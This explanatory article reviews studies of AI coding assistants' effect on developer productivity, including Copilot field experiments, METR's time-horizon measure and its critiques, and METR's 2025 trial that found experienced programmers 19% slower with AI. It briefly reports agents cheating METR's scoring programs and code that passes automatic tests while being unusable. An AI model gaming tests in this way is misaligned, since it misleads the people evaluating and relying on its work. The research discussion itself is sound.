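Cui and colleagues analysed three experiments covering ordinary paid work at Microsoft, at Accenture's offices in Southeast Asia, and at a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments to decide whether to adopt Copilot and shared the data afterwards. The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

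| Company | Experiment | Change in pull requests | 95% interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | Jul to Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined (4,867 developers) | | +26% | +6% to +46% | |

The average gives the most weight to the most precise estimate, so it mostly reflects the result from Microsoft. The electronics manufacturer had the most developers but contributes only 6% of the combined figure, because its staggered rollout left little time for comparison.

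The estimate is also for people who used the tool, and 30 to 40% of developers never tried it. Cui and colleagues therefore divided the effect of being offered Copilot by the increase in use that the offer caused. This enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. Suppose an offer raises the share of people using the tool by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, with a margin of error of 8 points. The implied gain for each additional user is 25%, with a margin of error of 20 points.

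The result applies to developers who started using Copilot because they were offered it, and they may gain more or less than colleagues who ignored the offer. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when use differed most between the groups. At Microsoft, few people signed up before the reminder emails of February 2023, and the control group got access in April, so use differed strongly between the groups for only about two of the experiment's eight months.

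Cui and colleagues also tried difference-in-differences, a method that doesn't rely on a random offer and that the customer-support study also used. It gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% in the experiment, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18% in the experiment. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but there was no consistent bias that a researcher could have subtracted.

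Pull requests are a noisy measure even with thousands of developers. A developer completed at least one in only 37% of weeks at Microsoft, 34% at the manufacturer and 13% at Accenture. Accenture had also started another experiment, which it abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The surviving data suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, but the estimate is so uncertain that a large gain is also possible. Including that experiment lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

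The larger gains for less experienced developers are also uncertain. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among more recent hires and 13% among longer-serving developers, and by 40% among junior staff and 7% among senior staff. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are more believable because they fit the pattern among support agents and writers. Recent hires were also more likely to adopt Copilot and keep using it, so some of the difference may come from long-serving developers who tried it briefly and stopped.

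Cui and colleagues had only indirect evidence about code quality. Developers with Copilot compiled their code 38% more often, which could mean that they wrote more code or accepted suggestions and ran them to see whether they worked. At Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17%, which suggests more trial and error. At Microsoft, that share barely changed, and reviewers' approval rate for pull requests rose by about 10%.

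A much smaller trial found no measurable gain in output. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave Copilot to engineers at a large software company for three weeks and asked them to keep a daily diary. The final sample had 35 engineers who were new to Copilot and 29 without it. Those with Copilot came to like AI coding tools more and find them more useful, but their trust in the tools did not change, and their pull requests and coding time did not change significantly. This is weak evidence against the larger study's 26% gain, which a three-week trial with so few people could easily miss. The effect may also have been small because engineers with access to AI tools reported using them in only 56% of diary entries, often because they had spent the day on meetings, planning or email.

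### Google's trial on a company task

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tried to combine the precise timing of a laboratory experiment with the kind of work a large company needs. In the summer of 2024, they randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to do the same task with or without three of the company's AI features. One completed code, another adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and the third changed code in response to a written request. Everyone received training in the features before the assignment.

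The task was to add a service that records a fictional product's messages to Google's storage system. Engineers started with ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to navigate and edit this code, write new parts, and update the tests until everything passed.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a saving of 16%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Paradis and colleagues estimated the saving at about 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. By chance, 44% of the engineers with AI normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of those without it, and engineers who coded that much were faster at the task regardless of AI. If the adjustment leaves out daily coding hours and seniority, the estimated saving rises to 26% and becomes statistically significant. The result suggests a modest benefit,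 but the trial was too small to rule out no benefit. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias because Google was testing its own tools.

More senior engineers finished faster in general, but the trial found no clear evidence that AI helped them more or less than junior ones.

### From one task to a working week

The web-server experiment found a much larger gain than the field experiments, partly because it timed a task that was almost entirely programming, while the field experiments counted output over whole weeks of work.

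Suppose a programmer spends 30% of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours, writing code. If Copilot makes that work 2.26 times as fast, the 12 hours shrink to 5.3. The other 28 hours of meetings, reviews and debugging stay the same, so she can do the same week's work in 33.3 hours. Dividing 40 by 33.3 gives 1.20, an increase in total speed of only about 20%. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

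total speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time affected + share of time affected ÷ speed-up on that share)

Even if the tool wrote all her code instantly, she would still need 28 hours for everything else, and her overall speed would rise by only 43%.

The effect on total speed depends heavily on the share of the week spent coding. If that share is 11%, as in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, the tool raises total speed by 7%. If it is 60%, the gain is 50%. A share of 37% would reconcile the web-server result with the 26% gain in the field. The two findings are therefore compatible, but this is a weak test because the range of plausible shares is so wide.

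The formula also assumes that all coding speeds up as much as the web server task did, but the Google trial casts doubt on that. It also timed a single programming task, without meetings to dilute the effect, yet the saving was less than half as large. The web server was a new, self-contained program of a familiar kind, whereas Google's engineers had to fit their changes into unfamiliar code and company systems. Paradis and colleagues think the main cause of the gap is more likely the participants, because freelancers vary more in experience than Google's staff. Because both the task and the people differed, the two trials can't show which mattered more.

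If AI saves 21% of coding time and coding is 30% of the week, total speed rises by about 7%. That is near the bottom of the interval for the field experiments. The true field effect may have been smaller than 26%, or developers may have divided their work into more pull requests. Copilot may also have helped with tasks other than writing code. Some engineers in the diary study used AI tools to replace web searches, write documentation and think through designs.

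The time saved fell from 56% in the web-server experiment to about 21% both in the field experiments and at Google in 2024. As with the early workplace studies, the drop is probably due more to differences in the work than to changes in the tools, and those differences could easily hide a real improvement in the tools.

### What the studies counted

In the review by Wittig and colleagues, the typical study used only about five of the 187 measures. Even "task completion time" could mean measured time, a participant's estimate of the percentage of time saved, or their agreement with a statement that they had worked faster.

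Among the studies that set out to measure productivity, 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Survey wording may account for some of the difference, because a developer who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity may mean either that it made no difference or that it slowed her down. These percentages count only the direction of each result, and several results may come from one paper, so they are a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

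Three-quarters of the 45 papers observed people only once, so they could not show whether people improved with practice. Wittig and colleagues also looked for factors that the productivity studies had used to explain their results, such as experience or task difficulty. They found 44, but 38 appeared in only one paper each.

They concluded that the measures differed too much to combine into an average effect. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies that did calculate an average, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. That supports the view that coding assistants helped on average, but the figure can't be converted into hours saved or extra software produced without knowing what each study measured and how much its results varied.

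## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish, from March 2025

In March 2025, METR proposed measuring AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, based on how long those tasks take a person. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which each model gets a percentage score. That percentage means little outside its own test. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly, because once the best models solve nearly every problem, researchers need a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

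*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the length of task that an agent can finish, called its time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones.

### The tasks and the people who did them first

The researchers began with 170 tasks that a computer program could score. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, which contains problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, which contains open-ended machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours. Early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail at everything that takes a person more than a minute, so METR also wrote 66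 tasks that take between one and 30 seconds. METR finished writing these short tasks before looking at any model's answers, so it couldn't favour tasks that would produce a neat trend.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script, a small program of typed commands |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
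| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |

Kwa and colleagues think that a ten-minute task is about as hard as the easiest meaningful step in a real software project, and that a one-hour task is about the shortest job someone might pay for on its own. A long task has to be a single piece of work. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

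METR then paid professionals to do the longer tasks and timed them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it recruited them mainly through its staff's professional networks. Recruits needed a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and had to pass a qualifying task. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own employees did the tasks that take only seconds, using a special web page because the usual set-up would have added more time than the task itself took. Altogether, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts.

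METR defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two people, you multiply their times and take the square root, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times differ by multiples, and one very slow person would raise an ordinary average a lot.

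METR left out failed attempts when it measured how long tasks take people. Many people seemed to fail for reasons unrelated to how hard the task is for an AI: they lacked a particular skill, got bored, or gave up early to move on to a task that paid better. But if one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR's method counts it as a two-hour task. Nobody had produced a usable time for 21 of the tasks, so researchers estimated how long they would take. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent passes one if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

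### From successes and failures to a time horizon

In the original study, agents attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. METR now uses six attempts per task, and its staff check suspicious runs for agents that cheated the scoring program. It gives less weight to tasks that are similar, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes, so four similar tasks together count as much as two unrelated ones.

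The next step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

probability of success = logistic(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to finish the task, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the probability is one half. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so the formula treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from four hours to eight. The value of b determines how quickly the probability of success falls with each doubling. The values of h and b are the ones that best fit the agent's record.

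Suppose h is two hours and b is 0.6. The logistic function gives an 80% chance of success when its input is about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours, or about a fifth as long. The 80% horizon is therefore about 24 minutes.

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
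| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. This agent would complete almost a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail a third of tasks half as long as its horizon. If b were 1.2, success would fall more sharply, and the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. A value near 0.6 is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

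The logistic curve is convenient but doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially as the time a human needs increases. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size.

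Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the margin of error by drawing task groups, tasks and attempts at random from its data 10,000 times and seeing how much the result varies.

### What METR found in March 2025

The study covered 13 leading models released since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Its 50% horizon is given as about 50 minutes in the paper's summary and 59 minutes in the detailed results, a difference much smaller than the margin of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

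The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days). At that rate, it more than triples each year. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. As a rough check, going from GPT-2's two seconds to nearly an hour in six years takes almost eleven doublings, or about one every six and a half months.

Models released in 2024 alone suggested that task length was doubling about every three months, but Kwa and colleagues had too few of them to tell a real acceleration from noise. The March 2025 levels are now out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November 2026, public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure.

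To see what had improved, the researchers read samples of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. But o1 gave up or submitted an unchecked answer in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because o1 could do the easier tasks and so failed on harder ones. Still, an agent that notices its mistakes and tries something else can keep working through a longer task, which probably explains much of the growth in horizons.

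Agents did worse on "messier" tasks. Kwa and colleagues measured messiness by scoring the longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as an unfamiliar situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional feature lowered success by roughly 8% compared with what the task's length alone would predict. But agents improved by similar amounts on cleaner and messier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

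That is fairly good evidence that the trend did not depend on the tidiest tasks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15 of them. They also chose the features partly because they expected current models to struggle with them, which may exaggerate the link between messiness and failure.

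Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to predict that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact horizon of today's models. Reaching that horizon would take about seven months longer, or one more doubling, if the starting horizon were half as long as measured, but nearly five years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

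### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write a whole program in one go and have less to look up. An agent can also run all night and still have a short horizon if it doesn't complete long tasks. In the March 2025 study, more than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay a Google engineer for the same work.

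A manager can't hand over every task shorter than two hours to an agent with a two-hour horizon. Even on one-hour tasks, the agent in the worked example fails about one time in three. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR in January 2026 that some tasks are only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because an error would be damaging or hard to notice. On the example curve, the agent reaches 98% only for tasks of about 80 seconds. That figure is an extrapolation, since METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, and almost none could have a faulty scoring program.

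How useful a 50% success rate is depends on whether the failures are predictable. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it puts at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the same pattern more generally. Agents got the same result on every attempt at 83% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

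So retrying after a failure helps less than it would if success were random. A manager who knew which tasks the agent could do could hand them over with some confidence, even long ones. But people are not very good at judging which tasks those are. The consultants who practised data science with ChatGPT became worse at guessing which problems it could solve.

The time an agent saves also depends on how long someone spends giving it instructions, waiting for it and checking its work, which METR's horizons don't include. Doubling the horizon therefore doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent may need help half as often but run into more complicated problems each time. METR also warns that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic tests, because code can pass the tests and still be unusable.

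The measure also applies mainly to software. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a simpler version of the method to other benchmarks. On science questions, maths contests and programming competitions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require using a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models misread the screen. In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human may not predict whether a model succeeds. OpenAI found no clear relation between its models' success on a set of freelance programming jobs and the jobs' pay, which should roughly reflect how long they take.

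### Two hours of whose time?

METR based its task lengths on skilled people who were new to each task. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, two hours.

This difference can be very large. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real jobs from one of METR's own software projects and timed the project's maintainers and outside contractors on some of them. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor nearly two hours, and the contractor's code still needed changes before anyone could use it.

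The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. One of the easiest jobs for a maintainer, adding simple comments to ten files, took less than five minutes. No agent managed it in 30 attempts. A contractor took an hour and a half, so by METR's method it was not a short task. But agents and contractors seemed to struggle for different reasons. The contractors often did not know the project's tools, while the agents knew the tools but got lost in the larger project.

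If the same ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. This is a rough guess from four comparisons in one project, but it explains how an agent with a long horizon could save an experienced programmer very little time. The same agent could save a newcomer much more, for the same reason that new support workers gained more from AI suggestions than experienced ones.

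### How precise the measurements are

METR's margins of error have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they grew as models improved. In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's January 2026 note, it was unclear whether the true value was closer to three and a half hours or six and a half.

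The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. When a model solves most of METR's tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the few it fails. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* (2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the models of 2025. In early 2026, METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, but even this collection soon had too few long tasks for the best models, and METR now describes any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

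Small decisions in the analysis also matter more when so few tasks are informative. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses a mistake in a setting meant to keep the fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR chose unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, so the doubling time would hardly change. Even so, METR's note argues that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

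### Errors in the human times

METR's usual calculation treats each task's human time as exact, although that time often comes from only a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The margins of error on the horizons grew by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

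The horizons were less certain. People vary a great deal in how long they take on the same task. If all of METR's human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. This error is hypothetical, and the calculation doesn't show that METR made it. At the original rate of progress, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about eight months. Such an error would affect any claim about what agents can do today, but it would not change the slope of METR's chart, because all the points would move up or down together.

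At least one likely error understates the models' horizons. When ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts as evidence that a task was longer, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR agrees in a note that including failures would lengthen the tasks, and adds that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25%, which would also make the models look better.

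METR also applied its method to the people it had timed. Their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. But METR bases a task's length on the times of the people who succeeded, and the average person it hired often failed at eight-hour tasks. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore does better than that average person.

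An error that affects short and long tasks differently is more serious because it can change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repairs to open-source software. The set's estimates of how long each repair would take were far too low for the easiest repairs. Four repairs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. These low estimates made the horizons of older, weaker models too short and the growth since then too steep. The resulting doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

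METR's collection could contain a similar error. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, newer models' measured horizons would be too low, and growth would be faster than the chart shows. METR also says in its January note that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make growth in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

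### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 using 228 tasks and 26 models. They used the models' successes and failures to estimate how difficulty changes with human time, allowing each doubling to add a different amount.

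They found that difficulty rises steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that moved from 4 to 15 minutes would seem to have made more than a year of progress at the original rate, and this could look like a step change on METR's chart, even though its chances of success on tasks of any length would have improved only slightly.

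METR's recordings suggest one possible reason the range is so flat, though Nguyen and Fithian don't settle the question. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Long instructions slow a person down without necessarily making the task harder for an AI.

The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's margins of error. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart is therefore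 a good record of how steadily models improved, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible growth patterns to METR's data. All four matched past growth about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows how difficulty changes for tasks longer than about a day. If there is another range beyond that point where difficulty barely rises with length, a slightly better model could go from one-day tasks to much longer ones in a single release.

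## The 2025 trial in which programmers worked slower but felt faster

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could finish about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled newcomer an hour. Between February and June of that year, METR tested whether models of this strength helped programmers who already knew their projects well. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still believed it had.

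### Real tasks in familiar projects

METR recruited through its staff's contacts, online forums and the contributor lists of popular open-source projects. Fifty-one programmers expressed interest, and 16 supplied the data. Becker and colleagues excluded three others, two because work on their projects had stopped and one who had used AI widely where the rules forbade it.

Most participants had more than ten years' experience as software engineers. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and contributed 1,500 changes. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, applied strict standards.

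Each participant listed bug fixes, new features and other work they wanted to do anyway, splitting jobs longer than two hours into smaller tasks where they could. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, allowing it on 136 and forbidding it on 110. When AI was allowed, participants could use any AI tool or none. When it was forbidden, they could still search the web but had to avoid all generative AI, including code completion.

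METR paid participants $150 an hour and gave them Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. They mostly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time.

The programmers recorded how much time they actively spent on each task, including any corrections that a reviewer asked for. Someone who waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes on changes added only the 20 minutes. They usually recorded their screens too, so METR could check the reported times. For the tasks with recordings, the length of the recordings implied a 25% slowdown and the reported times implied a 24% slowdown.

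### From recorded times to 19%

The simple averages differ by more than 19%: tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But by chance these tasks were also slightly harder. Before the coin toss, participants had forecast that they would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

log(time taken) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

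"AI allowed" is 1 if the participant could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty. Participants made it before they knew whether they could use AI, so the assignment can't have influenced it. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without, given the same forecast, and e^β is the time ratio. The estimate of β is about 0.17, which gives a ratio of 1.19. The 95% interval runs from 2% more time to 39% more.

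Working with logarithms keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. However, e^β equals the ratio of average times only if AI doesn't change how widely times scatter around the forecast. Becker and colleagues found no sign that AI changed this scatter.

They also repeated the calculation in several other ways:

| Calculation | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
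| Simple averages, without adjusting for difficulty | +34% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomized differently | +20% |
| Only participants who finished all their assigned tasks | +21% |
| Only participants who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | +14% or +23% |

The slowdown therefore doesn't depend on one choice in the analysis. But every row of the table uses data from the same people and mostly the same tasks, so the result could still be due to chance in the random assignment.

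### Expected, remembered and measured time

Participants had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. In a survey at the end, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to take 76 minutes, later estimated about 80 and actually took 119.

Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce the time tasks took by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. At least one economist predicted a large slowdown, but no machine-learning specialist predicted any slowdown.

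Participants' forecasts were nearly right for the tasks they went on to do without AI, but far too low for the tasks with AI allowed. The tasks took two hours on average, and those with AI allowed took 34% longer than the rest, which implies averages of about 135 minutes with AI and 100 without. Participants had forecast 87 minutes for the tasks with AI allowed and 106 for the others.

The programmers also had some sense of where AI would be more useful. It did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time (at least a third), and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. But they expected AI to help on many tasks where it slowed them down.

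### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found some evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not tell about the other ten. The trial was too small to test so many causes separately, so even the five are informed guesses.

One possible reason for the slowdown is that participants knew their projects so well. AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they had often done before and on tasks they could do from memory. Participants rated tasks on both measures before they were randomly assigned, but METR collected these ratings only for the second half of the tasks. In interviews, one participant said that AI had saved about three hours on a first attempt to write scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change. Another did not see how an agent could do better than the maintainer of a specialised part of the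 code. In *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, the writer Zvi (2025) calls deeply understood open-source projects close to a worst case for AI tools, because the programmer knows many local details that the AI lacks. Experienced support agents had also gained little from AI suggestions, but they did not become slower.

Some of this local knowledge isn't written down. One participant explained that a model would lack the context to keep a particular line of code that handles an odd case from an older version. The participant who maintains jsdom, a program that imitates most of a web browser, later described similar trouble. When he asked the agent to write many tests, it missed simple conventions, such as linking to the bug report at the top of each test, even though the neighbouring folders held many examples. He would have accepted the agent's style in a small new project, but consistency matters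 in a million lines of code, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions.

Participants also reported that agents did worse in large, complicated projects. One described an agent making strange changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove. But nearly all the projects were large, so the trial allows little comparison with small ones.

Unreliable AI output added to the work. Participants accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and solving it without help.

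METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings and cases of cheating, it analysed 84 hours, covering 74 tasks. When AI was allowed, participants spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and somewhat more with nothing happening on the screen. Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

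Checking and waiting probably don't fully explain the slowdown. On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, checking would take about 11 minutes and waiting about five. That is 16 of the 19 extra minutes, before subtracting any time AI saved on coding. Writing instructions and idle time presumably account for some of the rest. The recordings aren't conclusive, because METR labelled shorter ones first and the shares may differ on longer tasks.

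None of this explains why participants kept using the tools, since nobody had to use AI and a programmer who noticed it was slowing her down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led participants to use it too much, though they measured only the optimism directly and inferred the overuse. Several participants said being in an experiment sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive, but the slowdown didn't clearly differ between people who experimented with AI and people who used it as normal.

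The extra time might also have gone into better or more ambitious work. Participants wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though this difference could be due to chance. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown. METR also saw no obvious difference in quality between the code submitted when AI was allowed and when it wasn't.

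### Why slower work could feel faster

Participants had recorded how long each task took, but to judge how much time AI had saved them, they had to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. Individual tasks were little help because the times varied so much. The maintainer of jsdom spent more than four hours with AI on a task he had expected to take 30 minutes, and six minutes without AI on one he had expected to take 20. With this much variation, a person could easily do a dozen tasks without noticing a 19% slowdown. This explains why experience did not correct their expectations, but it does not explain why they had expected AI to help in the first place.

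People may judge time partly by effort. If instructing an AI and reading its draft is less tiring than writing code, an hour of it could seem shorter. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, but another noticed no difference. A reader of Zvi's review observed that editing a bad draft is a different kind of mental work from starting without one. The jsdom maintainer enjoyed making a game of getting the agent to do all of a repetitive job, but he didn't think it was faster. After the trial, 69% of participants continued to use Cursor. They may have valued this ease or believed that Cursor saved them time.

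Waiting could have a similar effect. Suppose a programmer takes 60 minutes to write some code herself. With an agent, she spends 15 minutes on instructions, 20 on checking and corrections, and 35 waiting or doing something else. The job takes 70 minutes but only 35 minutes of her attention. If she remembers only the time she spent working, she will think that AI nearly halved the work, although she finished ten minutes later. Whether she gained anything depends on what she did while waiting. One participant told METR that he spent such time on Twitter, and another wrote online that he got distracted and stayed away for much longer than the model took.

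The recordings support only part of this explanation. They show more idle time with AI, but participants spent only about 4% of their time waiting for output, far less than in the example. The trial also didn't test how people formed their memories of the work. It showed that they misjudged the effect of AI, but the explanation based on effort and waiting is conjecture.

### Objections and replies

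The trial had only 16 participants, each of whom worked both with and without AI. In *Are developers finally out of a job*, the computer scientist Recht (2025) argues that the trial therefore had no control group, and he doesn't believe its error bars. However, METR randomized tasks, so the tasks done without AI are the control group. This design is valid, but one task can affect the next. A programmer who learns something about the code while using AI may then do a later task faster without AI.

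The published interval mainly describes uncertainty about the effect on these 16 people. It became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues also allowed for the possibility of having recruited a different 16. The original interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, so a little widening would make it include no effect. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence that AI slowed these programmers down. It is much stronger evidence that AI did not save them the 20 to 40% of their time that they and the experts expected, because those savings lie far outside the interval.

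Another objection is that participants had too little practice. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR found that developers who had used it slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and that excluding each person's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to this kind of agent, also thought the short training was enough.

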